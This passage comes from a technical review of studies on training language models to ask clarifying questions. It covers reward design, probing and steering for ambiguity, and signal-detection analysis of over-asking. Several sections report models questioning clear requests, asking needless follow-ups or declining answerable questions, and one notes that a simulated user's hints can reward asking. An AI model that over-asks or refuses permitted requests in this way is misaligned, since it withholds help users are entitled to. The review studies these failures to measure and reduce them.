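- the share that are neither repetitive nor generic;
- the share that the user can answer;
- the estimated importance of the information requested.

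A set of questions that fails an early check earns nothing, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by asking about important topics.

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| CLARITI's base model after imitation only | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent sees the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

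CLARITI and GPT-5 differed by three bug fixes on the 250 test reports, so they are level on that measure. CLARITI's clearer advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. It also closed 75% of the gap between the damaged and full reports, whereas imitation alone closed 9%.

The errors that remained after the imitation stage also fit the view that training teaches a usable skill. The model often asked for details already in the bug report, or asked questions that would apply to almost any bug. A model would behave this way if it had learned what clarifying questions look like but not how to check what a particular report lacks. The later training reduced both kinds of error.

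It is less clear which part of the reward caused the improvement. Removing the score for answerable questions lowered success to 24.4%, but the share of questions that users could answer fell only from 37% to 34%. The imitation-only model's share was 38%. Such small differences don't obviously explain a gain of 12 percentage points in bugs fixed.

CLARITI's success probably doesn't come from recognising one model's writing style, because DeepSeek-V3 removed information from the training reports and GPT-5 removed it from the test reports. The test reports also came from different software projects than the training reports. But every test report was missing something, so the results don't show how often CLARITI would ask questions about a complete report.

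### When the hidden answer is the deleted detail

Both experiments still reward a model for recovering what a pipeline removed, so deletions that leave a request clear are a problem here too. Zhao and colleagues checked 50 of their degraded questions and found that 12% had checklists with unclear or unverifiable items. They traced the weaker cases partly to removed details that weren't strictly decisive. A model that answers such a question at the first turn loses 2.0, even if its answer is correct, while a model that asks for the irrelevant detail earns full marks. The model then learns the same mistake it would learn from a wrong label in imitation data.

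This model also gets no practice at answering a complete request immediately, because the rollouts that train it all start from degraded questions. Zhao and colleagues tested it on IN3, a set of tasks for assistants labelled as vague or clear. After training, it asked a clarifying question on 94.1% of the vague tasks, up from 64.7%, but the share of clear tasks it handled without a question fell from 100% to 62.5%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, in which case the fall represents three tasks.

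CLARITI's reward has a similar limitation. Its judge labels a question answerable if the answer is missing from the damaged report but present in the original. A question about something the user could easily check counts as unanswerable if the answer isn't in the original report. The model therefore learns to predict what reports usually contain, which may differ from what a user knows.

One result is hard to explain as a response to the marks that deletion leaves in a question. Zhao and colleagues trained a sister model on questions that kept all their details but had false claims added. Given degraded questions, this model obtained every missing detail in 80.7% of conversations, compared with 67.9% for the model trained on degraded questions. Its training data contained no deletions, so it can't have learned those marks there. A greater readiness to ask explains part of the result, since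 the model also asked needless follow-ups in 14.1% of conversations and questioned half of the clear IN3 tasks. But readiness alone wouldn't explain how it requested the right details, unless its questions were broad enough to draw out everything at once.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used real Google searches, with no deletion. Several annotators had supplied answers to each search, and each simulated user wanted one of those answers. Judging clarifying questions by the conversation turns that followed worked better than judging them on their own. With Llama 2 as the base model, the F1 score for matching users' answers was 32.8, compared with 28.3 for training with a standard single-turn reward model. The other two base models showed similar gains.

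Those models always asked a question. When Zhang, Knox and Choi trained a version that could either ask or answer, its choices matched human labels of ambiguity in 53.7% of cases. Asking at random at the same rate would match 52.1%. Letting the model choose when to ask raised the F1 score only from 23.4 to 24.3.

The low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the training failed, because it was meant to teach the model to ask when a question would improve the answer, whatever people thought of the wording. The model was better at recognising when it could safely answer directly, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choice. However, a simulated user can make a question useful for the wrong reason. For all three base models, the always-ask version gained more from later-turn judgements on unambiguous searches than on ambiguous ones. With Llama 2, the advantage over the standard reward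 model was 7.3 points on unambiguous searches and 2.5 on ambiguous ones.

Asking a question can help even when a search is unambiguous, because the simulated user has access to the answer and its reply may contain a hint. The evaluation counts a reply as a failure if it includes the answer, but not if it only hints at it. A real person who doesn't know the answer couldn't give such a hint, so a reward based on the simulated user encourages the model to ask when it merely lacks knowledge.

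### Rewards for information and for refusing

Another approach rewards a question for how much its answer narrows down what the user wants. Suppose that there are *b* equally likely possibilities, and that a reply *v* would leave *b*ᵥ of them. The expected information gain, measured in bits, is

log₂ *b* − Σᵥ (*b*ᵥ/*b*) log₂ *b*ᵥ

If Marino's has two branches, asking which one the user means gains one bit of information, and asking about a high chair gains nothing. If it has one branch, neither question gains anything. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used this idea to build a reward for agents that use tools such as booking services. Khebour and Krishnaswamy describe it as rewarding an exchange for how far it moves the agent's belief towards the user's goal. Deng and colleagues report that it improved task success in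 interactive tests while adding very few exchanges. An information reward directly penalises pointless questions, but it depends on which possibilities the agent considers. If the agent's belief leaves out the harbour branch, asking which branch the user means appears to gain nothing.

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) studies a related behaviour, declining to answer. It trains a three-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" and then identify what is missing, for example when a question asks for the value of *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. The paper deliberately excludes requests whose meaning is unclear, so its results concern underspecified questions and other unanswerable ones.

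Unlike AskBench's reward, theirs also covers answerable questions, which made up about 70% of the reinforcement learning data. On these, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and "I don't know" loses 1. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies the problem correctly. A model that solves half of the answerable questions and always identifies what is missing from the unanswerable ones should decline only when it thinks a question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable.

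Liang and colleagues report large improvements over the base model, including on Abstain-QA and SelfAware, two benchmarks built by other researchers. They describe the trained model's behaviour on unanswerable questions as competitive with much larger systems such as DeepSeek-R1. But neither benchmark tests whether the model identifies the missing information, and for SelfAware, Liang and colleagues report only how often the model declines unanswerable questions. A model that had only learned to decline more often would also improve on that measure.

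### Counting the candidates

Khebour and Krishnaswamy's experiment gives the most detailed comparison of training methods. It uses shopping conversations in which a customer says something like "What size is that jacket?", with nothing deleted from the request. The model sees the conversation and a list of objects the customer could mean, with their prices, brands, positions and other attributes. It can name an object or ask about one attribute, and it can ask at most three questions. A scripted customer always replies truthfully.

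The researchers calculated how many questions each conversation needs by using an oracle, a program that is given the right object in advance. It repeatedly asks about the attribute that best divides the remaining candidates until only one is left. Of the 2,483 test conversations, 1,701 need no question, 550 need one and 184 need two. The other 48 need at least three or can't be resolved with the available questions.

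All the trained methods build on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to copy the oracle's decisions, and the other methods start from the SFT model and learn from rewards. GRPO samples several conversations for the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so a useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation get equal credit. ArCHer trains a second component to estimate the value of each response. BACE, which Khebour and Krishnaswamy designed, leaves the SFT model unchanged and uses it to draft a question and an answer. A trained chooser then picks between them using a running record of which objects the replies have ruled out.

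The last two columns show how often each method reached the right object after exactly the oracle's number of questions.

| Method | Average reward | Two questions needed | Three or more needed, or unresolvable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.486 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT | 0.938 | 85.9% | 47.9% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66.0% | 25.0% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85.3% | 56.2% |

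These results complicate the claim that imitation is the problem. SFT did nearly as well as BACE overall, and GRPO and ArCHer did worse than the SFT model they started from. Imitation can evidently work well when the examples show the best decision at every step. But the oracle must be given the right object in advance, whereas reward training only requires checking whether the final answer was correct.

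SFT's examples included 18,600 synthetic conversations, because only 162 of the 11,082 real training conversations need exactly three questions. To make each one, the researchers kept a real ambiguous conversation but shortened its list of candidates and chose which object the customer meant. To check whether these changes were detectable in the text, they tested how well a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs could distinguish synthetic conversations from real ones that needed the same number of questions. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random synthetic conversation above a random real one, was 0.59 to 0.63. Chance is 0.5, and the AUC for distinguishing two random halves of the real data was 0.50 to 0.57.

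The signs that a conversation was synthetic were therefore faint. Synthetic conversations tended to have longer lists and vaguer requests, and 35% named a type, colour or pattern, compared with 53% of the real ones. The check is useful, but it compares synthetic ambiguous requests with real ones. Testing whether a surface cue signals when to ask would require comparing ambiguous requests with clear ones.

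That comparison needs no classifier, because a clear request comes with a list of one object and an ambiguous request with a list of at least two. The rule "ask if the list has more than one object" would correctly decide whether to ask a first question in every test conversation, without using the customer's words. All the trained methods scored about 1.000 on that decision. SFT trained on only 150 conversations scored 0.973, although it resolved just 33% of a sample that needed two or more questions. One untrained baseline also never asked about a clear request. It asks only when its confidence, divided among the listed objects, falls below 0.6, and its confidence is always 1 when one object is listed.

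Khebour and Krishnaswamy acknowledge that the list reveals this decision, and they report results separately by the number of questions needed. They don't run an experiment that removes the cue. That would require clear requests with several listed objects, where the conversation has already ruled out all but one. The training data has five such requests among the 7,405 that need no question, and the test set has none.

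Deciding when to stop is a better test, because the original list stays in view and the model has to work out which objects the replies have excluded. BACE uses ordinary code to record the exclusions. When the researchers recalculated this record as if no object had been excluded, the chooser changed 220 of its 690 decisions, nearly all of them in cases where only one object remained. SFT has no such record, but it stopped after the right number of questions in 89.1% of the conversations that needed two. The length of the original list may help it predict how many questions to ask, but naming the right object afterwards requires matching the customer's replies to the listed attributes.

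Relying on the list isn't necessarily a flaw, since here the list contains exactly the plausible readings. A booking assistant could search for Marino's before replying, count the branches that fit the conversation, and ask if more than one remains. Its decision would then depend on the branches in town rather than on the user's phrasing. The assistant would still have to recognise that the name needed checking and that the intended branch wasn't already clear from the conversation. In the shopping experiment, human annotators had already made those judgments.

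## The case that models already sense ambiguity and training changes whether they say so

A third view is that a model learns to recognize unclear requests mostly before clarification training, not during it as the two earlier views assume. People's writing is full of misunderstandings, follow-up questions and corrections, so a model that predicts text well may come to track when a phrase could mean two things. Assistant training then rewards answering, so the model doesn't use this ability. If so, clarification fine-tuning only has to teach the model to ask when it already detects ambiguity.

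That would explain why a little training can have a large effect, as it did in Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping experiment. But in that experiment a model could tell from the object list when to ask, so the result doesn't favour this view over the others. Models that have had no clarification training provide a better test.

### Judging ambiguity and asking about it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 labelled ambiguous and 425 labelled clear. They asked the models to answer each question, and another model checked whether the response contained a clarifying question. Separately, they asked the ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives the results for six of the models when they had no supporting documents.

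| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

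The last two columns support the "not showing" in the title, although the models had been told to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking questions. The evidence for "knowing" is weaker. GPT-4.1 labeled three quarters of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also half of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label to both kinds of question at about the same rate, so its answers gave almost no information about which questions were ambiguous. Across the ten models, the gap between the two rates ranged from 1.5 to 24.4 percentage points.

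Most of the models tended to say "ambiguous", perhaps because the prompt listed several ways in which a question can be ambiguous, while GPT-4 tended to say "not ambiguous". Neither tendency shows that a model can tell whether a particular question is ambiguous.

When Su and Cardie also supplied passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the models asked for clarification even less often, whether or not the question was ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% on ambiguous questions and from 5.4% to 0.5% on clear ones. Six of the ten models also became less likely to call an ambiguous question ambiguous. The passages ought to have helped the models notice a second reading, as with the three languages descended from Common Brittonic. Su and Cardie suspect that models rely on "superficial signals", treating the mere presence of passages as a sign that the question is answerable.

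Their figures suggest that this is incomplete. With passages, GPT-4o called 62.4% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80.3% without them, but its rate on clear questions fell further, from 61.9% to 35.8%. The gap between the two rates widened for nine of the ten models. So the passages made most models less likely to say "ambiguous" and somewhat better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

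Much like Zhang, Knox and Choi, Su and Cardie suspect that models don't ask because of the rewards used in training. The experiment can't test this because it compares finished models, not stages of training.

### Reading the signal with a probe

A model's verdict on a question is generated text, and it could be poor even if the model has the relevant information. Researchers can instead look at activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer for each fragment of text. One layer of a mid-sized model produces a list of thousands of numbers per fragment, and each position in the list is loosely called a neuron.

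A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations to see whether they carry some piece of information. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect questions that people have labelled ambiguous or clear.
2. Run each one through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations at one layer before the model writes anything. Average them over the question's fragments to get a single list of numbers, **z**.
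3. Find weights **w** and a constant *b* so that σ(**w**·**z** + *b*) is close to 1 for ambiguous questions and 0 for clear ones. Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Test the result on questions that played no part in the fitting.

A high score means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell the two groups apart.

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to three open models and two datasets, fitting each probe on 800 questions and testing it on 2,000. The probes were between 90.7% and 97.1% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that prompted the same models for a judgement, or measured the uncertainty of their next-word predictions, scored between 47% and 62%. Probes that read only one neuron in Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and three in Llama 3.1 8B, were still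 between 88.6% and 96.9% accurate.

The same neurons stood out on both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset worked on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the signal is general. They also ran the small probes on 1,000 trivia questions, most of them unambiguous, and the probes classified 88.7% to 98.5% of the questions as clear.

These scores support the third view less strongly than they appear to, because each clear question was made by adding a detail to an ambiguous one. For example, "Who was the president in 1989?" is ambiguous, and its clear partner is "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" Clear questions are therefore nearly always longer, and they contain more names and places. Both datasets share this pattern, so success in moving from one to the other doesn't rule out the possibility that the scores reflect length and detail. Trivia questions also tend to be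 long and detailed, so a length rule might well pass that check.

Averaging over fragments makes a question's length especially easy to recover. Suppose a neuron takes a large value *M* on the first fragment of any text and is near zero everywhere else. Its average over a question with *T* fragments is *M*/*T*, which depends only on the question's length. If each word is one fragment, the averages for the two questions about the president are *M*/6 and *M*/8. Many language models have a few neurons that behave roughly like this.

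Such a neuron would also explain why one to three neurons suffice, why the same ones appear in both datasets, and why the probes reach nearly their full accuracy before the fifth layer, which is early for a judgement that can depend on knowing how many countries had a president. This doesn't prove that the probes detect length, but Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier given only the length or the words, so their accuracy figures can't show how much of the signal is ambiguity.

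### When length is held nearly constant

*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) has a better design for this purpose. It swaps words in ambiguous sentences. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while "dress" leaves only one plausible reading. All three sentences are eight words long.

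Four open models did badly when asked whether such sentences were ambiguous. On the sentences with ambiguous structure, average accuracy ran from 36.0% for Mistral to 52.5% for Gemma, and Gemma reached its score by answering yes almost every time. Probes on the activations of Llama 3 and Gemma did far better. At the last noun and the final punctuation mark, they were at least 90% accurate from the fifth layer on. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, they were 85% to 90% accurate from the twelfth layer on.

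The probe data consisted of 142 variants of the telescope sentence, and the last noun was often the word that changed. A probe could therefore do well by learning which nouns name things one can look through. That knowledge is relevant to the telescope sentence, but it would not help with "Book a table at Marino's".

At the first layer, before the model has combined words with their surroundings, the probes could not separate the two groups. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, that the probes only recognise individual words, because they should have been able to do that there. The model must be computing something more, but that may be a richer meaning for "binoculars" rather than a judgement about the sentence.

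Raw probe scores need a baseline. Probes at the first noun and first verb scored between 60% and 70%, but these models process text from left to right, so at "saw" they haven't yet reached "telescope" or "dress". A score above 50% at that point must come from changes to the earlier words or from unequal numbers of ambiguous and clear sentences.

Karamolegkou and colleagues found clusters in the activations but no clear single direction for ambiguity. Many variants of both kinds were close to the original sentence, a textbook example that was probably in the models' training data. The researchers suggest that the models rely partly on memorisation.

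### What a control has to rule out

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a standard safeguard. Researchers also train the probe on a second task with arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising them, and trust the probe only if it does well on the real task and badly on the arbitrary one. This catches a probe powerful enough to memorise, but not one that relies on length, because the activations do encode length.

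A more useful baseline is the same kind of classifier trained on the words alone. If it scores 93% and the probe scores 95%, the activations add very little. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of systems that must decide whether to intervene or stay silent, includes a word-based baseline for every probe, along with a shuffled-label check. None of the ambiguity probing studies described above reports such a baseline. *FinInteract* (2026), which finds that the type of ambiguity in financial questions is linearly decodable, lists a word-based control and neutral added context among the checks still needed.

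Even a well-controlled probe would show only that a model's activations contain information about ambiguity. Activations contain a lot of information that never affects the output, so researchers can find out whether the model uses the ambiguity signal only by changing that signal and seeing whether the output changes.

### Changing the signal by steering

Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs. It replaces the normal activation **h** at some layer with **h** + α**v**, where **v** is the direction and α is the strength. If the output changes, the addition caused the change.

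Zhang and colleagues derived their direction from 100 ambiguous questions that a model had declined to answer or had asked the user to clarify, and 100 clear questions. They then steered each model on 500 ambiguous questions that it normally answered outright. The table shows the results on AmbigQA. "Abstained" includes both refusals and requests for clarification.

| Model | Probe accuracy, all neurons | Neurons in the small probe | Abstained after steering those neurons | Abstained after steering all neurons |
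|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.3% | 1 | 18.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.7% | 3 | 52.0% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.3% | 1 | 13.2% | 53.6% |

Changing three neurons shifted half of Llama's answers, and steering in reverse made Llama answer 56.2% of the questions on which it had previously abstained. These results don't establish that the direction represents ambiguity, because the two groups of questions used to derive it differed both in ambiguity and in how the model had responded to them. A direction that represented "decline to answer" would separate the groups just as well.

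The printed examples tend to support that reading. After steering, Llama responded to a question about the most-viewed video on YouTube by saying that it could not search for a specific video. Gemma, asked for the current prime minister of Iraq, said that it had no access to real-time information. Neither reply mentions a second interpretation. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their classifier would wrongly flag clear questions, but didn't report how steering affects responses to them. If steering caused just as many refusals on clear questions, it would be making the models less willing to answer in general.

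Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, do compare the effect on ambiguous and clear inputs. They used pairs such as "John and Anna are married" and "John and Anna are married to each other", and took the average difference in activations between the two members of each pair. They gave both members the same prompt, which asks for a yes or no on whether the sentence is ambiguous. Each sentence *s* then gets a score

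ψ(*s*) = log P(Yes | *s*) − log P(No | *s*)

and the effect of steering is ψ with the direction added minus ψ with it subtracted. A direction that merely made the model say "yes" more often would have the same effect on both members of a pair. Nikas and colleagues found a larger effect on the ambiguous ones, strongest in the lower-middle layers, though they describe the influence as weak.

In one of their examples, the question was when the current Dalai Lama was born, which is clear. When steered with the added direction, the model called the phrase slightly ambiguous and justified this by inventing a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965. It still chose the right answer, with slightly less confidence.

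The two versions in each pair share most of their words, so the pairs control for surface form better than Zhang and colleagues' questions do. The control is only partial, because while some rewrites swap one word for another, such as "worried" for "afraid" in "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car", many add words. Nikas and colleagues say they have not shown that these directions represent ambiguity itself, or separated ambiguity from uncertainty and difficulty.

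They also ran an experiment that bears closely on the third view. If a useful signal already exists, training that uses it should work better than training that ignores it. They fine-tuned models to answer questions while penalising changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions, and measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. For Llama 3.3 70B on AmbigQA, the error was 0.543 before training, 0.127 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.090 after the restricted version. When they used random directions instead of the ambiguity directions, it was 0.136.

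The ambiguity directions therefore improved on ordinary fine-tuning, while random ones did not. But ordinary fine-tuning alone produced 92% of the improvement. The experiment also measured confidence in an answer, not whether the model asked the user a question.

### Giving models permission to ask

If models sense ambiguity and only habit keeps them from asking about it, then telling them to ask when unsure should be enough to make them ask. Testing this requires a way to tell, independently of the model, when a question is needed. Reference games provide one. A speaker describes one of several visible objects, and a listener has to pick it out. Anyone who can see the objects can check whether the description fits more than one of them, in which case the listener needs to ask.

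Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, used games in which people had described one of three grids of coloured squares, with descriptions such as "Bottom left is bright pink". The dataset grades rounds by how similar the colours are, but doesn't label each description as ambiguous or clear, which such games could allow. Ali and colleagues first asked three image-reading models to identify the described grid, then repeated the task with an instruction to ask a question if uncertain.

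GPT-5-mini made fairly sensible use of its permission to ask questions. It asked in 6% of the easiest rounds and 17% of the others. In the first run, it was right 91% of the time overall but only 71% of the time on the rounds where it later asked, so it asked disproportionately about descriptions it found hard.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked more often, in 24% of rounds, but its asking was only weakly related to difficulty. On the 500 rounds that all the models played, its earlier accuracy was 78% on the rounds where it asked and 77% overall. On the full dataset the figures were 63% and 71%, a weak sign that it asked more on harder rounds. Ali and colleagues judged only 42% of its questions relevant to the task. When a person answered all of them, including the irrelevant ones, accuracy on those rounds fell from 77.6% to 74.1%. The smaller Qwen model almost never asked.

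For GPT-5-mini, an instruction was enough to connect some internal doubt to asking. For the large Qwen model, the same instruction produced questions that were only weakly connected to any such doubt. The model may lack a usable signal, or it may have one that training could connect to asking but an instruction can't. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't measure the model's activations.

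### The missing comparison

None of these studies tests the third view's prediction, which could be done by probing the same model before and after clarification fine-tuning, with controls for wording. If training only connects an existing signal to asking, the probe's accuracy should stay about the same, but the model should become more likely to ask when the signal indicates ambiguity. If the probe's accuracy also rises, training has probably taught the model something new about ambiguity.

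Researchers have made similar comparisons for other judgements. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) fine-tuned a model to answer questions about diagrams. Its answers improved, but the information probes could read from its activations stayed largely unchanged. The third view would predict this result, although the paper warns that activations can change in ways a linear probe doesn't detect.

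*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six open models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. On one task, judging whether statements were true, including some with a negation, probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model. Before this training, several models failed to use that information in their answers, and the training fixed the problem. On a second task, telling human-written German texts from machine-written ones, the same kind of training made the answers worse on average, although probes still separated the texts well. Training can evidently connect a signal to an answer or disconnect it, as the third view requires.

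Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of the second task, all news texts, to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages it now tended to mistake human writing for machine writing and vice versa. A probe fitted to news texts in the original model made the same reversal on the chats. Training had connected the answer to an existing signal that worked for news but was the wrong one for chats.

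The same could happen with clarification. A model may well contain a signal for ambiguity, and it certainly contains one for prompt length. Fine-tuning on degraded prompts rewards the model for using either signal to decide when to ask for clarification. If the length signal is easier to use, training could leave the ambiguity signal unused.

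## Whether trained models judge better or only ask more

Over-asking means asking for clarification when the request and its context already settle what the user wants. If training teaches surface cues, a trained model should question clear requests that look malformed, such as "Marino's Fri 7.30pm, 4 ppl". A model that has learned to detect ambiguity should instead direct its extra questions to ambiguous requests, even when clear ones look malformed. The same pattern should appear if models could already detect ambiguity and training taught them to ask when they detected it. Needless questions are therefore good evidence for or against the surface-cue view, but weak evidence of whether the ability existed before training.

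Any model can ask fewer needless questions by asking fewer questions overall, so a fair comparison has to separate how readily a model asks from how well it judges whether a question is needed.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, makes this separation. Let the hit rate H be the share of ambiguous requests that a model asks about, and the false-alarm rate F the share of clear requests that it asks about. Then

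d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here d′ is the model's sensitivity and c is its threshold. For a rate *p*, z(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1.

The formulas assume that the model assigns each request a degree of ambiguity and asks whenever that degree exceeds a fixed level. They also assume that the degrees follow one bell curve for clear requests and another, with the same spread, for ambiguous ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The threshold, c, is the position of the asking level relative to the midpoint between those centres, so a negative c means that the model asks readily.

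Suppose one booking assistant asks for clarification on about 84% of ambiguous requests and 16% of clear ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. Another asks on about 98% of ambiguous requests and 50% of clear ones, which gives a similar d′ but a c of about −1. The second assistant distinguishes ambiguous requests from clear ones equally well, but it asks half of the users with clear requests for clarification it doesn't need.

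Real models can differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the formulas to decisions about whether to act, counting an action as a hit when acting was right. On When2Call, a test of when to use a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

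Small tests often produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which uses the same formulas to study refusals of harmful requests, applies a standard correction by adding 0.5 to the number of positive responses and 1 to the number of requests.

With this correction, d′ and c can be calculated for Zhao and colleagues' reward-trained model, which asked more often about both vague and clear IN3 tasks after training. If the test had 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, d′ fell from 1.95 to 1.67 and c from 0.62 to −0.55. On these figures, the model became much more likely to ask but no better at judging when to. But 25 tasks are far too few to rule out a real change in sensitivity in either direction.

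### ClariEdge with and without hard negatives

The most direct evidence comes from ClariEdge, the IBM dataset that includes hard negatives. He et al. trained Granite-4.0-micro, a three-billion-parameter model, to output either "CLEAR" or a clarifying question. They used LoRA, a less compute-intensive form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They then trained a second version without the hard negatives. The table shows the size of each category and how often each version made the right decision.

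| Category | Training examples | Test examples | Correct, trained on everything | Correct, trained without hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 967 | 104 | 84.6% | 97.1% |
| Clear, easy | 1,800 | 200 | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Clear, hard negatives | 742 | 79 | 87.3% | 35.4% |
| All | 3,509 | 383 | 92.4% | 84.6% |

Without hard negatives in its training data, the model noticed more of the ambiguous requests, but it also questioned nearly two thirds of the clear requests that looked ambiguous. For the version trained on everything, H is 0.846 and F against the hard negatives is 0.127, so

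d′ = 1.02 − (−1.14) ≈ 2.16

c = −(1.02 − 1.14) / 2 ≈ 0.06

For the version trained without hard negatives, H is 0.971 and F is 0.646, so

d′ = 1.90 − 0.37 ≈ 1.52

c = −(1.90 + 0.37) / 2 ≈ −1.14

Sensitivity (d′) fell by 0.64 and the threshold (c) fell by 1.20, but the change in threshold is much better established. With so few test requests, the standard errors of these differences are about 0.37 for d′ and 0.19 for c, assuming the two runs are independent. The fall in sensitivity is less than twice its standard error and could be chance, while the fall in the threshold is more than six times its standard error.

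The model had become readier to ask specifically about requests that look ambiguous, as the surface-cue view predicts. Needless questions rose from 12.7% to 64.6% on hard negatives, but only from 1.5% to 2.5% on easy requests, or five requests out of 200. Under the bell-curve assumptions, a threshold low enough to produce the increase on hard negatives would have raised the rate on easy requests to about 26%.

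Part of the effect may come from the proportions of the training data. Removing the hard negatives raises the share of examples that call for a question from 28% to 35%. The rise is probably steeper among examples that have a conversation but no retrieved documents, since every hard negative is of that type. In the test set, ambiguous requests make up 31% of these conversation-only examples, or 54% without the hard negatives. A model trained on such a mixture might learn to ask more often about any conversation. But even if all five false alarms on easy requests came from the 50 conversation-only ones, the false-alarm rate there would be 10%, below the roughly 30% expected from a shift in threshold alone. Replacing the hard negatives with an equal number of easy conversations would have better separated the effect of the proportions from the effect of losing the hard negatives themselves.

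The version trained with hard negatives also missed more of the ambiguous requests, 16 compared with 3 for the version trained without them, though it asked 13 needless questions instead of 56. On this mix of requests, training without hard negatives would be better if a missed ambiguity did more than 3.3 times as much harm as a needless question.

On a test without the hard negatives, which are clear requests that look ambiguous, the version trained without them scores higher than the version trained on everything, at 97.4% against 93.8%. Sensitivity (d′) gives the same ranking, at 3.86 against 3.19, because it depends on which clear requests a test includes. A developer who tested only on ambiguous requests and ordinary clear ones would therefore choose the model that questions most of the hard negatives.

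### How far the ClariEdge scores can be trusted

The sensitivity of 2.16 is somewhat inflated. The hard negatives are all conversation-only, but 46 of the ambiguous requests came with retrieved documents, and the model caught all 46. It caught 42 of the 58 conversation-only ambiguous requests, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. The version trained without hard negatives would score about 1.3 on the same basis, if it also caught all 46 requests with documents.

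The trained models' perfect detection of ambiguity in requests with documents may partly reflect how the data was built. When clear requests with documents are included, Granite-4.0-micro scored 99.0% and Granite-4.1-3B, a newer model of similar size, scored 100%. The best model without training on ClariEdge scored 82.1%. But this is also the part of the data where ambiguous and clear questions come from different sources. A program attached about a quarter of the ambiguous questions to a conversation on another topic, so the trained models may have learned to recognise a question that doesn't belong. There are no hard negatives with documents to test for this.

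He and colleagues also tested Granite-4.0-micro in two domains absent from the training data, banking and telecommunications. It scored 92.6% and 90.2%, close to its original 92.4%. Its sensitivity against the hard negatives also held up well, with a d′ of about 2.6 in banking and 2.2 in telecommunications. They conclude that the skill is general to the task. The result shows that the model had not merely memorised the vocabulary of the training domains. However, the researchers made the new ambiguous requests and hard negatives by the same process as the old ones, so any cues the process leaves would have carried over too.

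The labels on the hard negatives are also the least certain. Two researchers disagreed on four of the 20 hard negatives in the sample. At that rate, about 16 of the 79 in the test set would be open to dispute. The model made 41 fewer correct decisions when hard negatives were removed from training, a drop too large for disputed labels to explain. But they do cast doubt on smaller differences, such as the seven requests that separate Granite-4.0-micro from Granite-4.1-3B on this category.

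### Over-asking without clarification training

Models can over-ask even without training on the task. He et al. gave seven models written instructions for deciding whether a request was clear. The next table compares three of these models and the untrained Granite-4.0-micro with the two trained versions. d′ and c are calculated from the reported counts, with the hard negatives as the clear requests.

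| Model | Asked: ambiguous | Asked: hard negatives | Asked: easy clear | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions only | 93.3% | 51.9% | 27.5% | 1.45 | −0.77 |
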